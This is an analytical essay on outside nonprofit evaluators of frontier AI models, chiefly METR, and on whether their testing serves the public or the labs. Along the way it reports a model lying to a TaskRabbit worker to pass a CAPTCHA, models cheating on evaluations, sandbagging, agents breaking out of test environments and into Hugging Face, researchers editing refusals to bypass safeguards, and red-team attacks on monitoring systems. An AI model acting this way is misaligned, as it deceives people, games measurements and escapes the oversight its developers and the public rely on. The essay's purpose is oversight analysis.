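# Should Outside Nonprofits Test AI Models for Danger, and Whose Interests Does the Testing Serve?

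## Who tests AI models from outside, and how it began

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. People in the field call them labs or frontier developers. Each lab tests its own models for danger. Since 2023, a few outside evaluators, organizations separate from the labs, have also tested some of these models or reviewed the labs' safety claims. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

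Outside evaluators mostly rely on labs to give them access to models. Supporters and critics disagree about whether that arrangement protects the public or mainly helps the labs.

### What a danger test is

A danger test checks whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause severe harm. Some danger tests look like exams, with questions on subjects such as virology. The main tests in this dispute mostly concern agents. An agent is a language model plus a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model run code or browse the web. The scaffold shows the model the result of each action and prompts it for the next one, until the model finishes or runs out of budget.

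In one of METR's tasks, the agent receives data files in one format and examples of how they should look in another. It must work out the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives the human time for this task as 56 minutes. A program scores the agent's work. Many tasks have a right or wrong outcome. When scores fall on a scale, METR generally sets the passing threshold at the level a skilled human reaches.

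Nothing about reformatting data is dangerous. The worry is that an agent able to do long stretches of skilled computer work unaided could also do long stretches of harmful work, such as copying itself onto new machines outside anyone's control. So METR boils the results down to one number, the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each agent's results:

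$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

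The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. "Half the time" is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

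To run such a test, METR's staff first try the model on a small practice set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run every task in a larger set six times independently, for about a thousand runs in all. Software and human reviewers check the results for cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the scoring. The process takes at least a week or two.

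The work on the practice set is an example of elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. A model's failure on a danger test is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to make it succeed. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a problem into steps, giving it tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A tester who skips them could underestimate a model by something like a generation.

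### From GPT-4 to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano led. Beth Barnes ran the project. In early 2023, OpenAI gave the team access to several early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model.

ARC Evals wanted to know whether GPT-4 was capable of "autonomous replication", meaning that it could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The researchers put the model in a loop with tools and a task, and let it choose its actions. They carried out the safe actions and faked the outcomes of any that could hurt someone. For example, an email to a target went to a researcher, who replied in the target's place.

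OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a now-famous episode in which the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which had been prompted to think out loud, reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and answered that it had a vision impairment.

Overall, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. But the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question), and it never had the final version, which OpenAI had improved in some relevant respects. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need both fine-tuning and the final version before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the released model.

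Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave a fuller account later that year in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They built four agents, three on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them twelve tasks. The tasks ranged from searching a computer for a password to stealing a real, consenting student's university login by email. A person graded each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete. On a task to list the ten most-read BBC articles, for example, retrieving any correct title from the BBC's home page counted as partially complete. When a model refused a task because its maker had trained it to, the overseer edited the refusal, changing "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and let the model continue. This very crude form of elicitation usually worked.

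The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the email theft, the agent researched a different person with the same name. The researchers had chosen tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the wild, so the failures were decent evidence that these agents were far from being able to replicate. Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that further training or a better scaffold could produce a much more competent agent from the same model, and that the results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

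ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit under the name METR on 4 December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. For the next two years it mostly tested one model at a time, but in January 2025 it was already arguing that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. A lab's own staff may use a model for months before releasing it.

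In October 2025 METR expanded its work beyond testing models by reviewing a pilot risk report from Anthropic. A risk report is a lab's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. METR (2025) described this work as an outgrowth of its model tests, and said its evaluation of GPT-5 had inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry. It did four more reviews of Anthropic's reports between March and November 2026. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot frontier risk assessments.

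In 2026 METR also began investigating incidents. During internal security tests, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer reported that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days in July and August working out how and why this happened, with access that OpenAI granted voluntarily. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded from the episode that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

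### The other evaluators

Other groups besides METR test AI models from outside, and not all of them are nonprofits. Apollo Research, which specialises in scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It gave growing demand as its reason, took money from investors, and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It also reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission first.

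Transluce, which launched in October 2024, calls itself an "independent nonprofit research lab" in *Our Purpose*. It is known mainly for Docent, a tool for analysing how agents behave. Docent's users include Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as METR and Apollo.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) explain in *SecureBio AI* that its tests have moved from whether a model knows biology towards whether it meaningfully adds to what a person could do with biology. Some of its work is for governments. SecureBio (2026) reported that the European Commission had picked it to build such tests, after an earlier award from the United States.

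### Four kinds of work

The term "third-party testing" covers at least four activities, which differ in how much the evaluator sees and how much it needs the lab's goodwill.

**An evaluator can test a public model without the lab's involvement**, either by using it as any customer could or by downloading it if the developer has published it. The evaluator doesn't need permission, and the lab can't delay the results. However, the model has already been released, and the evaluator learns nothing about what happens inside the company. METR labels three of its fifteen model reports "no company involvement", and all three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen series. The other twelve were partnerships.

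In a pre-deployment evaluation, a lab gives outside testers a model before releasing it to the public, often with additional access or information. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI because the model cheated so often that METR did not trust its own measurement.

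An evaluator who reviews a risk report examines the lab's argument and may not run the model at all. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Part of the argument rested on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, given its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Methodology reviews, which OpenAI lists among its uses of outside assessors, are similar in that the outsider examines how the lab measures and interprets risk.

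**Embedded evaluation.** An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that outside testing is meaningful only with this kind of access, because outsiders usually get the finished model and the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Two METR exercises in 2026 came close to this kind of access. In March a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and in October one person each from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities that testing the public model would not have found.

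### Why none of this is an audit

News stories often call these evaluators auditors. A financial audit checks a company against a fixed standard, and the auditor has a formal duty to report what it finds. AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for real audits of AI companies, uses the word similarly, to mean checking the companies' claims and comparing their systems and practices with relevant standards. Outside testing has mostly lacked such a standard. For example, METR judged whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed a critical threshold that OpenAI had set in its own safety framework.

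METR has been blunter about the limits of its early work than many of its critics. In a 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and called the 2023 work informal pilots or research collaborations. It said it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody had formally expected its findings to inform release decisions, and it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

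Some of that has improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had much better access and published its conclusions, which it says OpenAI's review did not change. But OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also defended the arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluation should run before a formal relationship adds friction.

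### The three positions

Supporters of close cooperation argue that only evaluators with deep access can check what matters, and that without them the public would have only the labs' word. Critics reply that because the testers depend on the labs for access and cannot stop a release, their work amounts to safety-washing, making a product or company look safer than the evidence warrants. A third camp wants evaluators to keep their distance from the labs, or wants bodies with real authority to do the testing. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, called for external auditors to take on this role in Fortune (2026). Two experts writing in Common Dreams after the Hugging Face attack called for a federal agency that could compel documents and testimony.

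## The case for nonprofits working closely with the labs

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has explained how she expects its work to do good. METR continually tries to determine how dangerous current and upcoming AI systems are. She wants an expert body with few conflicts of interest to do this so that an AI catastrophe doesn't take the world by surprise. She thinks METR should be "boring and neutral and straightforward", and should explain rather than persuade. If politicians become much more willing to act, METR can help them act sensibly. It can also find flaws in safeguards that a lab missed, and make labs more likely to share and analyse incidents that should serve as warnings. Barnes thought this approach had been broadly the same since METR began, though she may once have put more weight on conditional commitments, which are promises by labs to add safeguards once a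 model reaches some level of ability.

A group could pursue much of this from a distance, by studying public models and publishing the results. The case for working closely with the labs depends on further claims, some much stronger than others. A lab has a stake in how its own model is judged. The evidence that matters is private, and labs show it only to people they trust. Few governments have the skill or the power to demand it. A nonprofit that takes no fees can report bad results without losing business. Practices that labs try voluntarily now can also later become law.

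### The lab's stake in the answer

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the benefits of independent tests. Outsiders can check what a company says about its model and choose for themselves which risks to examine. They can also help developers improve their safeguards, advance a young science by trying several approaches to its problems, and keep governments informed.

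In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Barnes said that once a lab has spent perhaps $100 million training a model, it is hard not to use it. Testers inside a lab are always rushed, Barnes said, because a slow test delays a release. Barnes once worked at OpenAI, and recalled that many colleagues there, if asked the right series of questions, would put the chance that their work would kill everyone at 10% or 20%, but that this "just wasn't really connecting" with what they did.

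The obvious objection to outside testing is that a lab may learn nothing new from it, since labs know more about their models than outsiders do and have strong reasons to find out what the models can do. Barnes concedes much of this. Her impression was that the companies already knew roughly what METR had found about AI's ability to do AI research, and that METR's elicitation was about as good as theirs or slightly better.

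Her answer is that the testing is for the public and policymakers, not the lab. By default, this knowledge stays inside companies, which will readily show it to investors and recruits but not to the public or policymakers. Her example is KernelBench, which tests whether models can speed up the low-level code that AI systems run on. The public leaderboard showed gains of 1% to 5%, which made the models look useless at the task. After one METR researcher had worked on the problem for four weeks, models could double the code's speed.

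That seems right to me as an answer to the objection, but it has a price.

If the value of an outside test lies in what the public learns from it, a test whose results stay with the lab has very little value.

### What outsiders cannot see

Some danger tests are nearly meaningless without the lab's private records. A model that reasons at length before it answers could recognise a test and deliberately do a mediocre job, which researchers call sandbagging. As Barnes pointed out, its score would then be the same as a weak model's. One way to tell the two apart is to read the model's reasoning, but labs often hide it. Testers also need to know whether training has taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, and only the lab knows that.

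Outsiders also know little about unreleased models. Barnes suggested, as a "hot take", that testing before release could do harm if it delayed the release. A lab can usually withdraw a released model, and in the meantime outside experts can examine it and warn of any dangers. While the model stays internal, the lab may be using it to build a stronger one that nobody outside knows about. She would rather have evaluators see a lab's best models whenever it has them.

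Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though Hugging Face had announced the breach more than a week earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. By then or soon after, METR had documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

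METR wants outside investigators of the worst cases to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best evidence that private access is worth having. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. METR could hardly have reached that conclusion from public models alone, because it depends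 on how the companies use and monitor AI internally.

Testers sometimes need private access to a lab. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, for example, has to examine that monitoring. Barnes herself thinks most research on making AI safe would go better outside the labs, because downloadable models are good enough and a lab's security rules slow people down. Her view could be used to argue that testers don't need private access either, but it applies to work such as trying out a better training method, which a researcher can do on any decent model.

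### Earning a lab's trust

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Barnes thinks labs exaggerate the danger of sharing, because telling three people at METR an anonymised version of something a thousand employees already know barely adds to the risk of a leak. She also thinks labs find it easier to experiment with a small nonprofit than with a government, since fewer lawyers and government-relations staff have to approve it. But the labs have some reason to worry. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

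The problem with close cooperation is that a lab which chooses whom to trust also chooses who judges it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written after the Hugging Face attack, focused mostly on the week of 7 to 13 July. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, complained to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of the investigation, allowing data on only one week and limiting other access. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, and the senator suggested that the operation had been broader than OpenAI acknowledged. Representative Casar's office told the company that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for releasing information to the public.

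METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced some of its choices in its four-company assessment, though it stands by its conclusions. It let any company leave silently partway through, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Supporters can reply that limited findings are better than none, and that critics of the lab can use them, as Blumenthal's letter does when it cites METR's investigation. But Barnes's account of the American atomic bomb project should make supporters uneasy, because an evaluator who works under codenames is also helping to keep a secret. She told Wiblin that the project used secrecy to shut out scientists with ethical objections, such as Leo Szilard, and that almost no civilians oversaw the decision to go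 ahead with the first test despite a worry that it might ignite the atmosphere.

Private evidence can also reach outsiders through public disclosure and whistleblowers. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* called for labs to disclose dangerous capabilities and publish how they decide whether to build larger models, and for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Barnes considers whistleblowers essential even under regulation, because most oversight fails if a company lies. Trusted evaluators are the people who see private evidence routinely while no law requires more disclosure, but others could see it through these routes.

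### What governments can do

The United States still had no binding federal rules in the summer of 2026. Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) complained that labs were building and deploying powerful systems without legally binding standards for safety or transparency. At a hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Senator Maria Cantwell was still exploring the need for a strong federal testing apparatus, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

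Britain's AI Security Institute is the best counterexample, at least on skill. It says it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, and it has tested models before release. It also has access that no nonprofit can easily match to highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific routes to harm. Working out how someone might use a model to build a weapon often requires that information, so a government is probably the better choice for that kind of test. But the institute describes its pre-release testing as work done with companies, and skill doesn't give a tester the power to make companies cooperate.

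Barnes's remaining argument is that nonprofits may outlast government institutes. Political priorities shape a government institute's mandate, and a new administration might close it, whereas METR expects to keep raising money whoever is in office. Governments also draw on nonprofits' skills. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks, and it lists the British institute among its funders. This is a decent case for having nonprofits alongside government testers, but not for replacing government testers with them.

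### The freedom to give bad news

Barnes's example of what to avoid is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services. Losing Enron as a client would have hurt the firm badly, so it had a strong reason to approve dubious accounts. Because METR takes no fees from labs, it can refuse work more easily. Barnes said labs tended to want a promise to test every model on request, "so that we can say we've run an eval on them". METR turned down some requests because it thought the proposed test would give little assurance.

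Critics point out that a lab can withhold access as well as money. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Besides using labs' models for free, METR was then willing to accept gifts from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. It has since stopped accepting gifts from frontier-lab employees. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could still pay its staff if every lab stopped cooperating, but it could no longer review unredacted risk reports. A nonprofit therefore has less to lose than a contractor does, but it can still lose access.

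### From voluntary practice to law

Barnes's example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required some evaluations and written safety arguments. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Opponents had warned that the requirements would be costly and might grow over time, and nobody could point to a company that had already met them. If there had been a clear precedent, she argued, supporters could have said what compliance involved and how much it cost.

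Wiblin thought this was generous. He said the final bill required very little and failed for the usual reason, that rich and well-connected companies don't want to be restricted. Barnes then claimed only that good precedents make a bill harder to argue against.

The record since then gives that smaller claim some support. METR helped propose frontier safety policies, in which a lab states what it will do as its models become more dangerous, and most major developers have adopted one. According to its *Careers* page, METR also contributed to STREAM and AEF-1, two standards for evaluation methods. In March 2025 it advised the US government to prepare to require outside oversight of developers' safety and security plans above a certain scale.

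An accident, however, prompted members of Congress to act. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits by government-accredited auditors, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Representative Lieu's office. Barnes's theory of change assumes that political will may arrive suddenly like this, and that someone should have workable methods ready when it does. But the methods may not be ready. Before it changed its name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute judged the science too young for an independent test to certify a model as safe. A law that treated passing such a test as proof of safety would have contradicted the testers' own judgment.

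### Was access or capacity the bottleneck?

In October 2024, after Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, people argued online about why it hadn't committed to strong outside audits. An Anthropic employee said he knew of no third party that could currently perform one, so a full audit seemed to him "a fabricated option" rather than something Anthropic lacked the ambition to do. He noted that the company had promised to seek feedback from outside experts and was funding new evaluators. His colleague Sam Bowman had called the need for respected third parties the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic couldn't directly address.

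A critic answered that METR's own complaints had been about secrecy agreements and poor access, and that Anthropic could fix both by sharing models before release, giving better access and letting METR publish.

Barnes then joined in, agreeing that METR couldn't promise thorough tests for every leading lab at short notice and saying that it didn't want to discourage competitors or accidentally safety-wash. But she thought labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for work that took little of METR's time, such as commenting on a lab's test plan or placing one METR employee inside the lab to observe. She wrote that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more oversight but nobody useful was available. She added that if a formal arrangement existed and METR was too busy to run a test,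 METR would expect to say publicly that the fault was its own.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The Anthropic employee was probably right that no outside body could then have carried out a full audit, and Barnes was right that much useful oversight didn't need one. Later events have mostly supported her view. METR's review of Anthropic's unredacted pilot risk report and its later attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems both closely resemble the low-labour work she had described in 2024. METR needed access from Anthropic to do this work, but it didn't have to become a large auditing firm first. By late 2026 METR had also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

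As access has improved, capacity has become a serious problem too. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reproduces a May statement in which Barnes called METR and similar groups "woefully under-resourced". They were struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments requested. Hiring is the hardest part, because METR competes for staff with labs that can offer company shares.

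### What if the nonprofits refused?

If METR and similar groups declined to work with labs at all, the labs might face stricter scrutiny, find friendlier evaluators, or go without outside testing.

In 2023 and 2024, the most likely alternative to testing by nonprofits was no outside testing. Barnes said no lab was "banging down our door" for the kinds of oversight METR proposed. When Wiblin asked her in 2025 who would test models if government institutes didn't, she suggested specialist organisations such as Pattern Labs, which works on cybersecurity. She said METR might try to expand and do the job itself if nobody came forward and time was running out.

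By 2026 it had become more plausible that friendlier evaluators would emerge. Labs were asking for more assessments than METR could perform, and Barnes's account suggests that some of them wanted a test they could point to. A company willing to sell such tests would probably find customers. The best argument for refusing anyway is that METR's name carries more weight than an unknown contractor's, so labs would lose credibility by switching. This argument holds only if readers notice the switch, and few people outside the field could tell a demanding evaluation from a lenient one.

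The hope that refusal would bring stricter scrutiny is harder to assess, but the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence, since OpenAI cooperated with outside investigators and still faced scrutiny from Congress. The House audit bill and Public Citizen's letter both came in July, weeks before METR published its findings on 26 August. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which described the METR and Redwood inquiry as incomplete and limited in scope.

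But a break-in that makes national news is unusual. Most model releases don't get senators' attention, and a reassuring outside evaluation might well make a busy legislator less likely to ask questions. The case for cooperation is weakest on this point, and nobody has measured the effect.

Evaluators can also cooperate while refusing bad terms. Barnes said in 2025 that METR had mostly been "vaguely showing up and asking nicely", and hadn't yet pushed hard for better access. A year later, four labs joined an assessment even though they had no right to approve its final report, though each could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Labs will evidently accept terms they didn't use to offer, which suggests that METR could have asked for more than it did and asked sooner.

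## The case that testing serves the labs

Labs have mostly agreed to outside testing by choice, so they must expect to gain from it. Some gains, such as early warning of a dangerous flaw, benefit everyone. Critics focus on the others, which are credibility, free expert work, and an argument against stricter law.

### What a lab gains and what it pays

Labs and the public both want dangerous flaws found before an attacker finds them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, after OpenAI gave the centre early access. Britain's AI Security Institute found an attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied.

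Outsiders can also improve a lab's own tests. Before publishing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside reviewers examined the method over several weeks and how their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the other recommendations.

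Outside testing can also make a lab more credible. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, writes that outside assessments may "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". A test can build confidence in a claim without confirming it. Customers, investors and lawmakers treat a trusted lab better, whether or not it deserves the trust.

The labour can also be free. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that some decline. When METR declines, its donors pay for skilled work a lab might otherwise have to buy. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a 2026 essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligent AI, complains that evaluators test for the companies "for free, with no strings attached". The objection is weak when evaluators find security holes, since users benefit when the lab closes them, but it is stronger when the work mainly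 provides reassurance.

Outside testing also burdens labs by delaying releases, creating a risk of leaks, and sometimes causing accidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two sets of incidents at its outside testers. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a hacking exercise and found 19 cases in which they exceeded the intended limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. At Irregular, a security company, a badly configured test let a model reach the internet, where it broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests and when it allows testers to lower a model's safeguards.

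Embarrassing findings seem to hurt labs less than one might expect. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents this as an example of good reporting. It was, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publicising it. But a lab has less to fear from testing if it can cite a tester's unwelcome correction as proof of its own openness.

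### From a test to a reader's belief

In 2022 the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, made an earlier charge similar to safety-washing when it warned of "audit-washing" in checks on algorithms. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, the fund said in its report that a poor audit was at best meaningless and at worst could excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce. A danger test can do something similar only if the lab's documents draw on the evaluator's good reputation and someone who reads them, or perhaps reads about them in the press, then trusts the lab too much.

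For testing to serve the labs, a lab must first value having been tested more than the result. Barnes's account of the requests METR received suggests that some labs do. The evaluator must also agree to run the test, and METR hasn't always agreed.

The lab must then use the evaluator's name in a way that doesn't depend on what the evaluator found, and there is good evidence that this happens. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research and others "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". It used nearly the same sentence in a submission for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which governments read. OpenAI (2025) also named METR and Apollo in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, saying the collaborations had strengthened its risk assessments.

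"Validation" suggests that somebody checked the model and was satisfied, but OpenAI could have written the same sentence if METR had found something alarming. OpenAI does refer readers of the survey and the OECD submission to the findings in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models. Still, its own short mentions of evaluators don't meet the standard in its playbook, which asks evaluators to say exactly which claim a test supports and how they checked the result.

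The vocabulary may add to the effect. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering while dropping what made them strict. In engineering, a safety case is an argument that a particular system, in a particular use, meets a risk limit set by someone else. In the strictest class they list, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 times that it's needed. The labs' versions have no comparable number. Khlaaf and West, both of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, fear that officials who know the older meaning will approve military systems with only "a veneer of safety". That worry seems fair for defence buyers, but the term is less likely to mislead ordinary readers who have never heard of a safety case.

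The critics' account is weakest where it relies on the press. Journalists' coverage of METR's findings is often alarming, even if they call evaluators auditors. Forkast, a trade publication, cited METR's work on rogue deployments as one of several warnings to people investing in companies built on AI agents. Labs more likely reassure officials and corporate customers directly, through their own documents.

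Finally, the reader must believe more than the test supports. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that even many AI safety specialists wrongly thought METR had continuing access to labs' models before release. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* acknowledged "some confusion about whether METR is an auditor", and Barnes later explained that METR wrote it partly to dispel the idea that METR officially oversaw all the labs "and would tell us if anything really concerning was happening".

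METR's disclaimers are honest and protect anyone who reads its reports carefully, but they probably don't reach most of the people who are reassured by seeing its name. In its survey answer and its OECD submission, OpenAI names METR as a source of validation without repeating METR's warning that it doesn't provide oversight. Even METR, in its own list of publications, calls its work on GPT-5.6 Sol an "independent, predeployment evaluation", and a reader has to open the report to find the warning.

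More disclaimers in METR's reports wouldn't fix this. Evaluators could instead write access agreements that require a lab, whenever it names them, to add a sentence on what they found and what they didn't examine. This would put almost no burden on an honest lab.

### When alarming results sell the product

An alarming result can help a lab too. Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, argues that evaluators have two incentives to look for dramatic abilities: frightening findings do well in the media, and developers like them because a model that can plan and scheme sounds powerful. For example, a test that finds worrying skill at planning helps OpenAI claim that it is on track for human-level AI. Developers can amplify such findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and which results to feature in system cards.

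Leicht thinks this also distorts what evaluators study. Testing what a model can do produces a simple headline, while testing how often it misbehaves produces a percentage, and 1% makes almost as good a headline as 50%. Evaluators therefore get little reward for the more careful measurement, though it may be more informative about the actual danger.

METR's time-horizon chart is the best-known example of a safety group's work being used to promote investment in AI. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it is agents' performance on long tasks, and cited METR's measurements. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, infers that the chart has probably brought more money into AI development. The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the forecast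 of steady progress in computer chips. Gordon Moore said the law had become partly self-fulfilling because companies invested to keep up with the curve.

A reply to the essay points out that METR published the chart in March 2025, so it can't explain earlier progress, and that models improve with computing power and data with or without the chart. This answers the strong claim that the chart drives progress, but not the weaker, very plausible claim that it helped some companies raise money. But those investors could also see the companies' products and revenue and dozens of other benchmarks, so the chart's own contribution may be small.

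Heidy Khlaaf has made a related objection to alarm about AI in general. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, she said that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this well short" of the company's data, according to the AI Now Institute. If she is right, describing the break-in mainly as evidence of the agents' power flatters OpenAI, because an unstoppable model sounds better than poor security. Investigators can avoid this by reporting both what the model did and which ordinary precautions would have prevented it.

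If critics of testing say that reassuring results help a lab by making it look safe and alarming ones help by making it look powerful, then no result could count against their argument. Both effects can be real, because they work on different people. A legislator may relax after reading that a model poses little risk, while an investor gets excited about the same model's abilities. But alarming results can also scare customers or give legislators a reason to act. Critics need to show that the lab gains more than it loses, and they mostly offer examples of the gains.

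Investors' use of the chart is also a poor argument against working closely with labs, because METR could measure most released models without a lab's help and investors would still use the chart.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

Leicht's most original argument is that each time a lab releases a model despite worrying test results, people get more used to ignoring such results. When he wrote, no country required a new model to pass a particular test before release, and labs' own promises were vague. The evaluators who reported worrying results rarely said whether the labs should have released the models.

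Leicht described a dilemma for evaluators. If the tests show that current models are seriously dangerous, their release is a scandal and evaluators should be demanding that it stop. If the tests only show where the technology is heading, and today's models are acceptable, then the dramatic talk about them is overblown and gives people a reason to dismiss later warnings that matter more. Leicht believed the second was true. He imagined opponents of regulation pointing out that evaluators had worried about o1, that OpenAI had released it anyway, and that nothing terrible had happened.

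Many results are ambiguous, which makes this worse. If a model schemes when a tester gives it a goal and an opportunity, a worried reader will focus on the scheming and a sceptic on the tester's setup. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that looks like either animal. This ambiguity makes it hard to agree in advance on what result should stop a release.

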